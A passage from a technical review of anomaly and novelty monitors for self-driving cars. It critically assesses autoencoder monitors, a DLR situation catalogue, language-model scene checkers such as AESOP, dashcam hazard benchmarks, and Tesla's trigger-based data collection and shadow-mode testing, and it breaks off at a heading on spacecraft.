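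The Clausthal group's own earlier experiments give reason for caution about both methods. Rausch, Motamedi Sedeh and Zhang (2021), in *Autoencoder-based Semantic Novelty Detection*, trained an autoencoder on handwritten digits but left out 2, 3 and 5. It recognised letters as novel but missed 83 percent of the unfamiliar digits, which look much more like the familiar digits than letters do. The researchers then redesigned the network and, instead of comparing pixels, used a classifier to label both the original and the rebuilt image. The new monitor raises a flag if the labels differ. It caught all 100 unfamiliar digits but also flagged 20 of 100 familiar ones. Rausch and colleagues regard false alarms as less critical than misses, but a car that made an emergency stop for one familiar image in five would be unusable.

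In *Towards exploring adversarial learning for anomaly detection in complex driving scenes*, Habib, Cho and colleagues (2023) tested GANomaly on Berkeley DeepDrive, a public collection of street scenes. They trained it on 6,239 images without bicycles, motorcycles, riders or trains. The test set had 902 other images with none of the four and 957 with at least one. One way of computing the anomaly score flagged 3 of the 957 novel images and 16 of the 902 familiar ones. The other flagged about half of each group, which is close to chance.

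The network reconstructed a motorcycle as well as anything else in the picture. The test was also partly at fault, because the novel objects were small and some images labelled "train" show no visible train. The paper reports an accuracy of 96.3 percent, but the researchers obtained it by scaling the scores of novel and familiar images separately. A monitor on the road could do that only if the images were already labelled as novel or familiar. Habib and colleagues concluded that the method had not succeeded on these scenes.

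Aslam and colleagues cite both papers for their methods but do not discuss these results or say which method ran on the ID.3. The group may have improved the methods since then, but it has published no rates that would show this.

### A person lying on the road

In the second parking-lot test, an actor lay on the ground in the path of the ID.3. The perception network had learned to recognise pedestrians, but none in its training data were lying down. The Anomaly Monitor flagged the scene, the car made an emergency stop and the system saved the sensor data. The team retrained the network with the recording and staged the scene again. This time the network recognised the person as a pedestrian, the monitor raised no flag and the car made no emergency stop.

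Aslam and colleagues claim extensive vehicle testing in their abstract, but the paper reports only the tests with the poster and the person lying on the road, and describes the evaluation as initial and qualitative. The test shows that the parts work together, since a flag stopped the car and produced a recording that the team could use for training. A single trial does not show how reliably they work, because a monitor that catches half of all people lying on the road would pass it half the time.

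The repeat trial shows that the monitor does not flag everything. But the paper gives no false alarm rate, so readers cannot tell how often the car would stop for a shadow or a plastic bag on an ordinary trip.

The team also tested each monitor separately and has not yet validated the switch to the rule-based fallback. The fallback, too, could have trouble recognizing a person lying on the ground if its rules describe a pedestrian as an upright cylinder. It might still detect an obstacle of unknown type, which would be enough reason to stop, but this would need to be tested.

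### Why the monitor fell silent

The missing flag in the repeat trial is weak evidence that the car can now handle the scene. Rausch and colleagues describe the group's procedure for autoencoders, in which engineers retrain the perception software with new recordings and then use the same recordings to retrain the autoencoder. The autoencoder learns to reconstruct a person lying on the ground, so its novelty score falls whether or not the perception network has learned anything. Aslam and colleagues do not say whether they retrained the ID.3's monitor. If they did, the missing flag shows only that the scene is now part of the monitor's training data.

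The network's correct label is better evidence, but the team tested the network on the same staged scene it had just trained on. A fairer test would use images of other people in other clothes and postures, on other roads and at night, and keep those images out of the retraining.

Besides labelling the person correctly, the software has to estimate their distance accurately, early enough to brake, and plan for someone who will not move out of the way. In the first trial, the monitor's emergency stop protected the actor. The monitor no longer provided that protection in the second trial, and the paper does not report whether the car braked, steered around the actor or was even moving. Retraining improved the car if the planning software now responds properly to the recognised pedestrian without needing an emergency stop, but otherwise it removed the safeguard that had stopped the car.

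Models also make errors on familiar inputs, so to show that the car responds safely to people lying down, engineers would have to measure how often it detects them, at what distance, and whether it then stops in time. They should also test the retrained monitor on other unfamiliar scenes, because an autoencoder that has learned to reconstruct more kinds of image may now reconstruct some that it should flag.

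### A catalogue of known situations

A car with cameras, radar and lidar generates about 5 gigabytes of data a second, or 18 terabytes an hour. Developers usually record whole drives and search them for novel material later, which creates a storage problem. To address it, Saxena, Grundt and colleagues at DLR proposed selecting the material while the car is driving. They presented the idea in *Towards Runtime Detection of Novel Traffic Situations* at a workshop in October 2025, and the proceedings appeared in December.

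Their method needs no training data. They define a traffic situation, σ, as a snapshot of the road users at one moment, with their positions and states and the lanes around them. A specification, S, is a logical formula about such snapshots, for instance that the car is in the right lane and no other car is in range. Each specification covers every snapshot for which its formula is true. The catalogue, TC, is a finite set of specifications, and a situation is novel if it satisfies none of them:

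σ is novel if and only if σ ⊭ S for every S in TC

The symbol ⊭ means "does not satisfy". Software on the car continuously checks the current situation against the catalogue. The car starts recording when no entry fits and stops when one fits again. The recording will not show how the novel situation arose unless the car also keeps a buffer of the preceding seconds.

Novelty therefore depends on a catalogue that experts control. They add an entry once they have enough recordings of that kind of situation, so "known" means that they want no more data about it. Saxena and colleagues also treat the entries as conditions inside the car's ODD, but having plenty of recordings of a situation does not show that the car can drive in it safely. As with the retrained Anomaly Monitor, a situation stops raising flags because someone has changed the reference it is compared with.

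### Three entries for a two-lane highway

In the paper's example, the catalogue is empty at first, so the car records everything on its first day on a two-lane highway. The experts then review the recordings and write three entries:

- S1: the recording car is in the left lane.
- S2: the recording car is in the right lane, and no other car is in range.
- S3: another car is in the left lane, at least 50 metres behind the recording car.

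They draw each entry as a diagram, from which they derive a formula. If y is the recording car's position across the road, S2 becomes:

y_right < y < y_left, and the list of objects in range contains no car

Here y_right and y_left are the edges of the right lane. The published formula uses the edges of the left lane, apparently by mistake, since the text and the caption both refer to the right lane. A monitor with that error would record an empty right lane as novel. Anyone can find the error by comparing the formula with the caption, but a fault in an autoencoder's weights can't be found by this kind of check.

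Suppose that on the second day the recording car stays in the right lane and another car overtakes it.

| Moment | Entry that fits | Result |
|---|---|---|
| No other car in range | S2 | Known |
| A car in the left lane, 70 metres behind | S3 | Known |
| The same car, now 30 metres behind | None | Novel, so recording starts |
| The same car alongside, then 40 metres ahead | None | Recording continues |
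| The other car out of range | S2 | Known, so recording stops |

The experts watch the recording and recognise an ordinary overtaking manoeuvre. If they have enough recordings like it, they can write an entry, S4, for a car in the left lane that is alongside or less than 50 metres behind or ahead. They check the entry by running the recording through the monitor again. Every moment should now match an entry in the catalogue, and the car will no longer record manoeuvres of this kind.

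The more broadly experts write each catalogue entry, the more unusual situations the recorder can miss. S4 as worded here specifies positions but not speeds, so it also fits a car that is standing still in the left lane or driving the wrong way, and the recorder would ignore both. If S4 required the other car to be moving forwards at a normal speed, those cases would count as novel. Narrower entries would require a larger catalogue, though, and Saxena and colleagues acknowledge that writing entries takes experts' time. The recorder can also miss an unusual event made up of ordinary snapshots, such as a driver repeatedly overtaking and falling back. The group plans to extend the method to sequences.

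The group tested the monitor in the CARLA driving simulator and shows one run with an empty catalogue and one with the three entries. Because the simulator supplied the sensor values, the runs test the monitor's logic, not a real car's perception. The paper does not report how much storage the method saves or how many important situations it fails to record. Tests with larger datasets, real drives and automotive hardware are still to come.

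Roads less regular than a straight highway may also be a problem. In *Abstract Scene Graphs*, Saxena, Westphal and Fränzle (2025) criticise several formal languages, including the catalogue's, because they lack a suitable way to represent curves and need constant conversion of sensor signals. Their alternative represents a scene as a network of objects and relations. Matching such networks is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case, and they say this limits the alternative's use during driving.

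### What each monitor misses

The example catalogue would miss the person lying on the road because its vocabulary contains only cars and lanes. S2 rules out other cars but not people, so if someone lay in the right lane of an otherwise empty highway, S2 would still fit and the car would record nothing. Snow and glare also go unnoticed unless an entry mentions them. Experts can add pedestrians to the vocabulary and the entries, but only if they think of it beforehand. Kaakai and colleagues' takeoff function, whose ODD lacked a parameter, had the same weakness.

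The catalogue also depends on correct perception. If the perception software reports a car that does not exist, S2 no longer fits and the engineers get a useless recording. If it overlooks a real car, the condition that no other car is in range appears to be true, and the monitor treats the situation as known. Overlooking a real car is worse because the engineers get no recording of the perception failure.

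The Anomaly Monitor can in principle flag a person lying down, snow or glare without anyone having described them beforehand, although the Clausthal group has shown this only for the person lying down. It produces a heat map of the unusual parts of the image, and an engineer has to guess what made them unusual. With the catalogue, the engineer can see exactly which condition failed. In the overtaking example, the other car was 30 metres behind, but S3 requires at least 50.

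A statistical monitor can also miss familiar objects in a strange arrangement. A car driving the wrong way on a highway looks much like an oncoming car on a country road. Rausch and colleagues give the example of two similar images of a zebra crossing, one in which the car has to stop for pedestrians and one in which it may drive on. Aslam and colleagues claim that the Anomaly Monitor would flag a cyclist doing a wheelie, but they report no such test.

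Statistical detectors can also work from data other than images. In *Unsupervised Learning for Detection of Rare Driving Scenarios* (2025), Le, Manhardt and colleagues applied one to 100 hours of driving on European roads. They divided the data into six-second windows and summarised each by features such as changes in speed, weather, lane keeping and collision risk. The detector picks out windows that are easy to separate from the rest, so it can find unusual combinations of ordinary values without a catalogue.

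Evaluation was difficult because nobody had labelled the rare events. The researchers wrote rules to stand in for labels, such as poor lane keeping in severe rain, and also inspected video of the events the detector found. Agreement with the rules does not show that the detector can find events the rules leave out, and finding those events is the main reason for using a detector that needs no rules.

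A developer could run a statistical monitor and a catalogue-based monitor in the same car, since they miss different situations. The catalogue-based monitor could catch the wrong-way driver, if the catalogue's entries specify direction, and the statistical monitor could catch the person on the ground. Together they would raise more false alarms than either would alone, which matters less if a flag only starts a recording.

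## Language models that judge whether a scene makes sense

Statistical detectors and catalogues can both miss a scene in which every object is familiar and only the combination is strange. When one Tesla followed a truck loaded with disconnected traffic lights, its display showed a stream of traffic lights passing through the car. Other Teslas have braked sharply for a picture of a stop sign on a billboard. Elhafsi, Sinha and colleagues (2023) call such cases semantic anomalies in *Semantic Anomaly Detection with Large Language Models*.

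They argue that no single component is to blame for these failures. The truck was carrying traffic lights, so the perception software was arguably right to detect them. Common driving datasets do not distinguish working traffic lights from those a car should ignore. Even a perfect measure of the detector's uncertainty could miss the problem, because the detector may be both confident and correct.

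A car can also fail to react when it should. *Action-Conditioned VLM Monitoring for Autonomous Vehicle Semantic Anomalies* (Adejumo, Ankalkope and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a pressurised fire hose lying across a lane. The hose resembles flat debris, so the car drives over it. The safe response is to stop for the hose but keep going past the billboard.

People can usually interpret such scenes easily. Large language models, neural networks trained on vast amounts of text, can answer many questions about everyday situations, so researchers have tried using them as monitors.

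### Describing the scene in text

In Elhafsi and colleagues' system, the object detector OWL-ViT matches two camera images a second against a list of phrases that combine objects with places, such as "near the road" or "on the bridge". The software inserts the matching phrases into a prompt for text-davinci-003, an OpenAI language model. The model answers whether each object is common on the road, whether it can influence the car, whether the car can drive safely near it, and whether it could cause an unsafe manoeuvre. The model then classifies the scene as normal or anomalous. The prompt includes a worked example about a pedestrian with a bright green balloon, which a car might misclassify as a green light.

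The team tested the monitor in the CARLA simulator. In 20 drives, the car passed ordinary stop signs or traffic lights. Another 49 drives included an anomaly: a stop sign on a billboard or poster, a traffic light on a truck, or something unexpected in the next lane, such as an elephant or a boat. According to the paper, every anomaly made the car stop somewhere unsafe, such as the middle of an intersection.

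| Monitor | Detection rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Language model with OWL-ViT's descriptions | 92% | 22% |
| Language model with correct descriptions from the simulator | 100% | 8% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 48% | 21% |
| SCOD, which measures the object detector's uncertainty | 30% | 7% |

Many of the errors came from OWL-ViT, which sometimes described a real stop sign as an image on a billboard when the scene had no billboard. On drives past ordinary traffic lights, the false alarm rate reached 46 percent.

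The scoring rule favours detection because it counts an anomaly as detected if the monitor flags it at least once while it is in view, but counts false alarms image by image. At two images a second, a monitor that flagged 22 percent of images at random would catch 92 percent of anomalies that stayed in view for five seconds. However, the Mahalanobis distance had almost the same false alarm rate and found only about half of the anomalies, so the rule is unlikely to explain all of the language model's lead. At the same image rate, a 22 percent false alarm rate means nearly 1,600 false alarms an hour.

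The language model was poor at finding ordinary perception errors. In testing, it caught 9 percent of the errors made by the car's object detector, while SCOD caught 80 percent at a similar false alarm rate. A car would therefore need both kinds of monitor.

Elhafsi and colleagues left the question of how the car should respond for later work. They sampled two camera images a second, but this does not show that a language model could answer that quickly on the road.

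### A fast check followed by a slow one

*Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models* (Sinha, Elhafsi and colleagues, 2024) addresses the delay with a system called AESOP. The system converts the description of a scene into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. Like SMIRK-style detectors, it then uses a distance and a threshold to compare this embedding with those from trips on which the robot performed well. If none is similar enough, a larger language model writes out its reasoning and chooses whether to carry on or perform one of several fallback manoeuvres.

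The team tested the fast check on the CARLA scenarios from the 2023 paper. With embeddings from Mistral, a language model with 7 billion parameters, it detected 95 percent of anomalies with a 5 percent false alarm rate. With MPNet, a much smaller model, it detected 69 percent at the same false alarm rate. GPT-4V, a large model that accepts images, detected 89 percent with a 10 percent false alarm rate when it reasoned in writing first. But the Mistral and MPNet checks received correct lists of objects from the simulator, so their results don't account for perception errors.

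A version that computed embeddings directly from camera images avoided that assumption and detected 86 percent, again with 5 percent false alarms. But when the researchers removed the test routes from the stored examples, false alarms rose to 57 percent. The check was flagging unfamiliar streets even when nothing on them was strange. A robotaxi service expanding into a new district could have the same problem.

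A separate test of the slow stage used written descriptions of an air taxi's surroundings. GPT-4, writing out its reasoning, called for a fallback for 89 percent of the dangerous anomalies, such as a nearby fighter jet, and for 10 percent of the harmless ones.

While the slow model works, the planner has to keep the fallback manoeuvres available. During normal operation, it repeatedly computes a route to the goal together with at least one route to a recovery region, a place where the robot can remain safely. For a drone, this could be another landing site. After a flag, the robot follows the recovery plans, which all begin with the same K steps, where K is the longest time the slow model may take. If uᵢ(t) is the control command at time t in recovery plan i, then for any two recovery plans i and j:

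uᵢ(t + k) = uⱼ(t + k) for every step k until the answer is due

The robot does nothing that would rule out any of the recovery plans before the slow language model chooses one. Sinha and colleagues prove that the robot will stay within its safety limits and reach the chosen region within a fixed time. The proof assumes that a feasible recovery plan exists at the start, that the model of the robot's motion is correct and that the language model's answer arrives on time. It does not guarantee that the fast check detects the anomaly or that the language model chooses the right manoeuvre.

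In 500 simulated drone flights, AESOP reached the chosen recovery region every time. A planner that kept recovery plans but ignored the slow model's delay succeeded in 23 percent of flights, and one that started planning a recovery only after the slow model's answer arrived succeeded in 15 percent. In tests with a real quadrotor, an unfamiliar keyboard on the ground triggered the fast check, and the slow model correctly allowed the landing. When another drone occupied the landing pad, the quadrotor diverted to a different pad.

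### How far a car travels during the delay

The simulated flights assumed an answer within 1.5 seconds, but the team's measurements show that written reasoning can take longer. The distances below are for a car at a constant 70 km/h.

| Stage | Average time | Distance travelled |
|---|---|---|
| Object detection and MPNet embedding | 0.05 s | 1 m |
| Object detection and Mistral embedding | 0.35 s | 7 m |
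| GPT-3.5 Turbo with written reasoning | 3.1 s | 60 m |
| GPT-4 with written reasoning | 18.9 s | 367 m |

A car that brakes at 6 m/s² stops from 70 km/h in 32 metres. If it keeps its speed until GPT-3.5 Turbo answers and then brakes, it needs 92 metres. If it starts slowing at 2 m/s² as soon as the fast check flags the scene, it covers 51 metres before the answer and needs another 15 to stop at full braking. With GPT-4, the gently slowing car would stop after 95 metres, about nine seconds before the answer arrived.

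The planner must therefore guarantee that the car can reach a safe state on road already confirmed to be clear, whatever the language model answers. With a model as slow as GPT-4, the car has to begin stopping before the model answers, and the answer determines only whether it drives on. If the hazard is 40 metres away, even GPT-3.5 Turbo answers too late, and ordinary collision avoidance has to handle the hazard.

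K also should not be set from an average, because it has to cover the slowest answer. GPT-3.5 Turbo's response times had a standard deviation of 0.85 seconds, and a query to a remote computer can fail altogether. Sinha and colleagues leave open how the system should choose a fallback when an answer misses its deadline. For a car, the safest default is probably to complete the stop if the place is suitable.

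Frequent false alarms would make this approach hard to use. At its threshold, the fast check flags about 5 percent of ordinary scenes. If it ran ten times a second, that would average one false alarm every two seconds, though many would come in clusters. A car that slowed each time would brake needlessly, which the monitor is supposed to prevent. Sinha and colleagues suggest learning from the slow model's judgments so that the same harmless object does not trigger the fast check again.

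### Dashcam hazards and newer detectors

*Evaluation of Large Language Models for Anomaly Detection in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) later tested several language models on real recordings of edge cases, but it reports qualitative observations rather than detection rates.

A larger effort is 2COOOL, a workshop and competition on hazards outside the labels that a driving system learned. AlShami, Rabinowitz and colleagues (2025), in *2COOOL*, describe about 700 dashcam videos from three collections. One of these, COOOL, includes kangaroos, wild boars, smoke and drifting plastic bags. For each clip, the competitors' software has to:

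- estimate the time until the hazard or accident;
- classify the clip as a hazard, an accident or neither;
- identify the type of hazard;
- determine whether the camera car and other road users are involved, and how many;
- rate the severity of any crash.

A vision-language model, which accepts images as well as text, then turns these results into a short report. The organisers planned to compare the reports with reference descriptions using the standard measures METEOR, CIDEr and SPICE, and to have experts rank the best entries. Their paper gives no winning scores because they wrote it before the competition opened.

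Such measures score a report by its similarity to the reference text, and a fluent report can score well while naming the wrong hazard. AlShami and colleagues accept that automatic scores are insufficient, so they also use human judges. The task is closer to searching a fleet's recordings than to monitoring a moving car, because the software has to find and describe an incident but does not have to do so before the car needs to brake.

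Adejumo and colleagues' detector also works on video, but it assesses what the car did. The same scene can be normal or anomalous depending on whether the car drives on or stops. A vision-language model processes a short part of the clip that ends before the decisive moment and predicts whether the car should continue, slow, stop or wait. The detector then compares this prediction with the car's actual movement.

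The team tested it on 235 computer-generated clips, of which 110 showed the wrong action. The detector caught 77 percent of these, with a 12 percent false alarm rate. The same model without the two-step procedure caught 54 percent, with a 7 percent false alarm rate. In a variant where people marked the decision time in each clip, the detector caught 65 of 70 needless reactions to something harmless. It caught only 19 of 40 failures to react to a real hazard, which is the more dangerous error and the one in the fire hose example.

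Another gap is that the comparison rule treats "continue" and "slow" as compatible, so a car that drives on at full speed when it should have slowed down counts as normal.

The researchers also trained the model on some of the clips. It then scored 94 percent on variants of the scenarios it had trained on, but only about 73 percent on clips from other scenarios. The Clausthal group's repeat trial with the person lying on the road could likewise overstate how well a model handles unfamiliar scenarios.

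The median answer took 46.9 seconds on a data-centre processor, long enough for a car at 70 km/h to travel more than 900 metres, so Adejumo and colleagues present their system as a tool for analysing events afterwards. There are no published road-vehicle tests of any system described here, and the only physical machine among them is AESOP's quadrotor.

### Hazards outside the question

The wording of the prompt can also determine which hazards a model reports. In *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models*, Shin (2026) compared what models report when given a narrow task with what they report when asked about everything. The title refers to experiments in which people counting basketball passes overlook a person in a gorilla suit.

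Most of the study concerns radiology, but it also includes 36 driving scenarios described in text. Each combines one of six scenes involving the vehicle ahead with one of six hazards, such as a child entering the road. Shin gave the scenarios to four models from OpenAI and Anthropic, using three different instructions. Two of the four models then checked whether each answer mentioned the hazard.

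| Instruction | Driving hazards reported | Radiology findings reported |
|---|---|---|
| Report all hazards or significant findings | About 100% | About 100% |
| Report on the vehicle ahead, or assess a lung nodule | 58–97% | 8–53% |
| Report only that, and mention nothing else | 8–33% | 0% |

Each range runs from the lowest to the highest result among the four models. The strictest instruction is to leave the hazard out, so it is unsurprising when a model obeys. The middle row is more worrying because its instruction does not forbid mentioning a child in the road. Shin suggests that the driving hazards were harder to suppress than the radiology findings because they were more conspicuous.

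Newer models also varied. On 24 radiology scenarios with a narrow task, GPT-5 never mentioned the second finding in its valid answers, while Claude Opus 4.8 mentioned it in at least 83 percent. A more capable model is not necessarily safer in this respect.

These driving results do not show how often a car's monitor would miss a child. The hazard was already in the text, so the models did not have to recognise it in an image, and none of them controlled a vehicle. The study also has a single author, Shin, who used language models as judges and calls for larger-scale replication.

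Still, the result matters for how engineers write prompts. A monitor asked only whether a stop sign is real might not report a child beside it. Elhafsi and colleagues' prompt covers every object on the list, but it cannot cover an object that OWL-ViT missed. Adejumo and colleagues instruct their model to distinguish real hazards from pictures of them. This may partly explain why the model did better on harmless pictures than on real hazards, but the paper does not test that explanation.

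Asking a second model an open question can help find what the first model left out. In 24 radiology scenarios, Shin gave another model the original description and the first model's report, and asked it to find important omissions. It found all of them. In 24 other scenarios with nothing to find, it raised three false alerts. The extra step would add to the delay on the road, but it would be practical for reviewing recordings.

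### Using the explanation afterwards

A written explanation can help engineers trace the source of a novel situation faster. "A truck is carrying an inactive traffic light" is more informative than a high novelty score or a heat map over part of an image. Engineers can group similar explanations, search for other cases and consider whether to add training data or change the planning software. Unlike DLR's catalogue, the monitor does not need an expert to list the relevant condition beforehand.

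A language model's explanation for an alarm may describe a hazard that does not exist. Elhafsi and colleagues' monitor raised one alarm because "a building by the road" might block the car's view, although it treated similar buildings as normal elsewhere. It also misread "house on the sidewalk" as a house obstructing the way.

Missed hazards are harder to correct because they leave no explanation to check. In one case, the model classified a stop sign on a billboard as normal, on the grounds that an autonomous vehicle should be able to recognise and obey stop signs. For both this billboard and the building, changing the order of the objects in the description reversed the classification. Engineers could run the same scene with its objects listed in several orders and review any disagreement, but this would miss mistakes that occur in every order.

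The monitor's explanation may be sensible and still not identify why the machine failed, because the monitor has no access to the driving software's internal calculations. Elhafsi and colleagues tested a similar monitor on a simulated robot arm that puts coloured blocks into bowls. In 250 trials, they added an object that resembled a block or a bowl, such as a spatula with a purple head next to purple blocks. The language model flagged 86 percent of these objects as possible sources of confusion, which broadly matched human judgement.

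The arm failed in 136 of the 250 trials. The model flagged 83 percent of those failures, but it also flagged 90 percent of the successful trials, so its flags did not predict failure. The arm also failed in about 30 percent of trials without any added object, sometimes by repeatedly reaching for an empty part of the table. At that rate, roughly 75 of the 250 trials would have failed anyway, so the lookalike object may account for fewer than half of the failures.

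The same could happen with a car that brakes near a billboard showing a stop sign. The monitor would plausibly give the billboard as the cause, even if the real cause were a false radar detection. If engineers accepted that explanation, they might add pictures of billboards to the training data and leave the radar fault unfixed. They can test the explanation by replaying the recording in simulation with the billboard removed. If the car still brakes, they need to look for another cause.

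## Turning flagged recordings into training data at Tesla and on a spacecraft

When engineers trace a failure to a gap in the training data, one recording is rarely enough to fill it, although the Clausthal group retrained its network on a single staged scene. A company with a large fleet can collect more examples from its cars, but they record far more than anyone can store or label. A spacecraft has a similar problem because its radio link can carry only a fraction of its camera images. Both need a way to choose which recordings to keep.

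### Searching a fleet for one kind of scene

Suppose a car mistakes a bicycle on the front rack of a bus for a cyclist riding towards it. *System and Method for Obtaining Training Data* (Karpathy, 2025) describes how engineers can collect more scenes like this. It is a European patent that Tesla applied for in 2019, when Andrej Karpathy led its AI work.

Engineers train a simple model, the trigger classifier, on perhaps a hundred or a thousand images, some of which show a bicycle on a rack. The classifier takes its input from an inner layer of the driving network, often the second to last, so it needs little extra computing. The company sends the classifier to its cars wirelessly without changing the driving software.

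Each car then scores its camera images and saves those that score above a threshold. Engineers can add conditions, such as a limit of one recording every 30 minutes. The car uploads the recording with details such as its location, speed and steering angle. People label the recording, and the company trains a new driving network on the enlarged dataset.

A trigger classifier searches for something engineers have already identified, so it is not a novelty detector. Engineers have to find the first bicycle on a bus some other way. The classifier also depends on the driving network's inner layers. If the second-to-last layer represents a carried bicycle and a ridden one identically, a classifier that uses that layer can't separate them. An earlier layer may still preserve the difference, and in the patent's design, engineers can choose which layer to use.

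The size of the fleet makes even a poor classifier useful. Teslarati, a news site, reports a claim by Ashok Elluswamy, Tesla's vice president of AI, that the fleet generates the equivalent of 500 years of driving every day, or about 4.4 million hours. Suppose, for illustration, that a bicycle on a bus appears once in 10,000 hours, and that the classifier catches 90 percent of these cases but also raises a false flag every 100 hours. The company would receive about 400 useful recordings a day and 44,000 useless ones. With a much higher threshold, the classifier might catch only 10 percent of the cases and raise a false flag every 100,000 hours. The company would then receive about 44 useful recordings a day and 44 useless ones, which would be far easier to sort.

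A safety monitor that missed 90 percent of hazards would be worthless, but a data collector can still be useful at that miss rate because more examples will come later. However, the recordings that pass the high threshold are probably the ones most like the initial images, so the new data may lack bicycles that are partly hidden or badly lit.

Many of the recordings will also be near copies, such as several of the same bus on its morning route. Engineers can compare the recordings' feature vectors and keep one recording from each group with very similar vectors. Cutting a drive into overlapping pieces also produces copies. Le and colleagues started a new six-second window every three seconds, so most moments in their 100 hours of driving appear in two windows. A list of the 100 strangest windows could therefore contain only about 50 events. Copies waste labelling effort, and they distort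 test results if one copy goes into the training data and another into the test set.

The patent describes a design and doesn't show whether Tesla uses it. But *Tracking the Elusive Stop Sign*, an article about one of Karpathy's presentations, describes a search for stop signs that gave Tesla tens of thousands of new examples.

### Seven rounds in shadow mode

Karpathy gave the fullest public account of the process in June 2021, at a workshop on autonomous driving. Tesla was removing the radar from its cars and needed a network that could estimate the distance, speed and acceleration of objects from cameras alone. The figures below are Tesla's own, as reported in TechTalks' *Tesla AI chief explains why self-driving cars don’t need lidar* (2021) and Dynamically Typed's *Karpathy on Tesla Autopilot at CVPR'21*.

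| Item | Tesla's figure |
|---|---|
| Triggers for collecting recordings | 221 |
| Time to develop them | 4 months |
| Rounds of collection and retraining | 7 |
| Videos in the final dataset | 1 million, each 10 seconds long |
| Labelled objects | 6 billion |
| Size of the dataset | 1.5 petabytes |

A million ten-second videos total about 2,800 hours, which is less than 0.1 percent of the fleet's daily driving by Elluswamy's later figure.

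Some triggers looked for contradictions, such as a difference between two cameras or between a camera and the radar. Others looked for situations the engineers expected to be difficult, such as tunnel exits and cars with objects on the roof. Karpathy was asked whether software could write the triggers. He replied that general triggers would not represent the network's actual errors well, and that a person has to realise that tunnels are a problem. DLR's catalogue depends on experts for a similar reason, although its experts describe what they want the car to ignore.

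Tesla tested each new network in shadow mode, in which the network ran in customers' cars without controlling them. Software compared its output with the older network's output, the radar data and the driver's actions. Engineers examined the contradictions, adjusted the triggers, turned wrong predictions into tests and added similar examples to the training data. They then retrained the network and repeated the process.

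Most of the labelling happened automatically on Tesla's servers. Software there can use networks too large to run in a car and can process a video backwards as well as forwards. If a truck hides a car for two seconds, later frames can show where the car was. Radar measurements were used as a further check, and people corrected the results. Two months after the talk, Tesla claimed that it had collected and labelled 10,000 clips within a week, according to CleanTechnica's *Observations on Tesla’s AI Day* (2021). According to the article, the same work would take human labellers several months.

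Shadow mode lets a company test software on real roads without exposing anyone to its mistakes, but it finds an error only when two sources disagree. If the new network, the old network and the radar all miss an obstacle and the driver happens to steer clear of it, no comparison reveals the miss. The Clausthal Function Monitor has the same weakness. The project also removed one of its sources of error reports when it built cars without radar.

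Shadow mode also can't show what would have happened if the software had been controlling the car. If the software would have braked but the driver didn't, the recording shows only the consequences of not braking. In *A Peek into Tesla's Autonomous Future*, Elluswamy (2025) acknowledges the related problem that a network can do extremely well when engineers compare its choices with recorded driving and still drive badly when it controls the car.

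Karpathy said that the camera network had become a hundred times better than the radar, and that with a large, clean and diverse dataset and a large network, "success is guaranteed". Neither account of the talk includes an independent measurement or the improvement from each of the seven rounds. Both describe how the process works, but not how much of the gain came from the triggers and how much from having more data.

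### What Tesla has disclosed since 2021

Touretzky's *notes from Tesla's AI Day* (2022) describe how Tesla collects data while a person drives. The software continues to plan in the background, and the car saves a recording if the driver does something the software would not have done. In one example, the software would have yielded to a car standing at the entrance to an intersection, but the driver recognised that the car was empty and drove past. Tesla said that it built a test set of 126 videos for this situation alone and drew on 13,900 others for further data.

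By 2025, Tesla had replaced its separate perception and planning software with one network that turns camera images directly into steering and acceleration. In his talk that year, Elluswamy said the ways of collecting data still included explicit triggers and small networks aimed at specific scenes. Another method compares the driving network's predictions with what happened.

The change affects labelling, because a network that produces steering and acceleration can learn from what a driver did, without anyone drawing boxes around objects. But the driver's action is a good label only if the driver acted well, so a person or a program has to select the good driving. A recording may be unusual because the driver made a mistake.

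Elluswamy (2026), in *Building Foundational Models for Robotics at Tesla*, says that Tesla's self-driving software is available on 1.3 million vehicles and that its driverless taxis operate in Austin, Houston and Dallas. The talk's evidence about rare situations is mostly selected videos. In one, cyclists fall into the path of a driverless car, which swerves around them. These videos show that the software can handle such scenes, but not how often it fails in similar ones.

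### Weighting and testing the new data

Adding recordings to the dataset doesn't ensure that the network learns from them. If 500 clips of bicycles on bus racks are added to a million others, they make up 0.05 percent of the data. Engineers can use each of them 20 times as often during training, which raises their share to about 1 percent. If they repeat the clips much more than that, the network may memorise those 500 scenes, or miss a real cyclist in front of a bus by treating the bicycle as one on a rack.

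A fair test of the retraining uses recordings that engineers kept out of it, unlike the Clausthal group's repeat trial. Tesla's process, as Dynamically Typed describes it, turns the wrong prediction into a test and trains on similar examples. Engineers have to separate the training and test data by place and day as well as by recording, because two clips of the same parked car are nearly the same test.

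Passing every test is weaker evidence of reliability when there are few tests. If new software passed all 126 videos of the car at the intersection, and the videos were an independent sample of such situations, the true failure rate could still be as high as 2.4 percent at the usual 95 percent confidence level. For a much rarer hazard, engineers may have only five or ten recordings, too few to demonstrate reliability.

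Retraining also changes how the network responds to other situations. Suppose that one situation in 10,000 involves a bicycle on a bus, and retraining cuts the car's failure rate there from 50 to 10 percent but raises it in ordinary situations from 0.10 to 0.11 percent. Over ten million situations, the company avoids 400 failures with bicycles and causes about 1,000 elsewhere, which a test of only the bicycle case would miss.

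Fixing one failure can introduce another, so developers run regression tests, which check new software on situations that the old software handled correctly and on failures that earlier releases fixed. In 2026, Elluswamy compared this problem to whack-a-mole and called evaluation the hardest part of self-driving. At Waymo, for example, an update introduced a failure involving stopped school buses. A random sample of the fleet's driving makes a poor test set because most of it is uneventful highway driving, so Tesla uses the triggers that flag recordings to build a more balanced one.

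Elluswamy showed a case in which Tesla's software drove too close to a pedestrian walking a dog at night, and the person in the car intervened. Replaying this recording with newer software is difficult because the newer software steers wider, so after the first moment its cameras would be in a different position from those in the recording. Tesla therefore uses a world model, a network that takes past camera images and a driving command and generates the images that should follow. The driving network responds to these images with its next command, which the world model uses to generate more images.

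Tesla trains the driving network and the world model on the same datasets, so a kind of scene that is rare in the data may be both difficult for the driving network and inaccurate in the world model. Hodge and colleagues describe this danger for synthetic examples in general. The generated pedestrian also behaves as the world model predicts. Passing a replay is useful evidence that an old mistake is gone, but a developer would still need to check the world model against recordings of what people actually did.

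### Choosing images on a spacecraft

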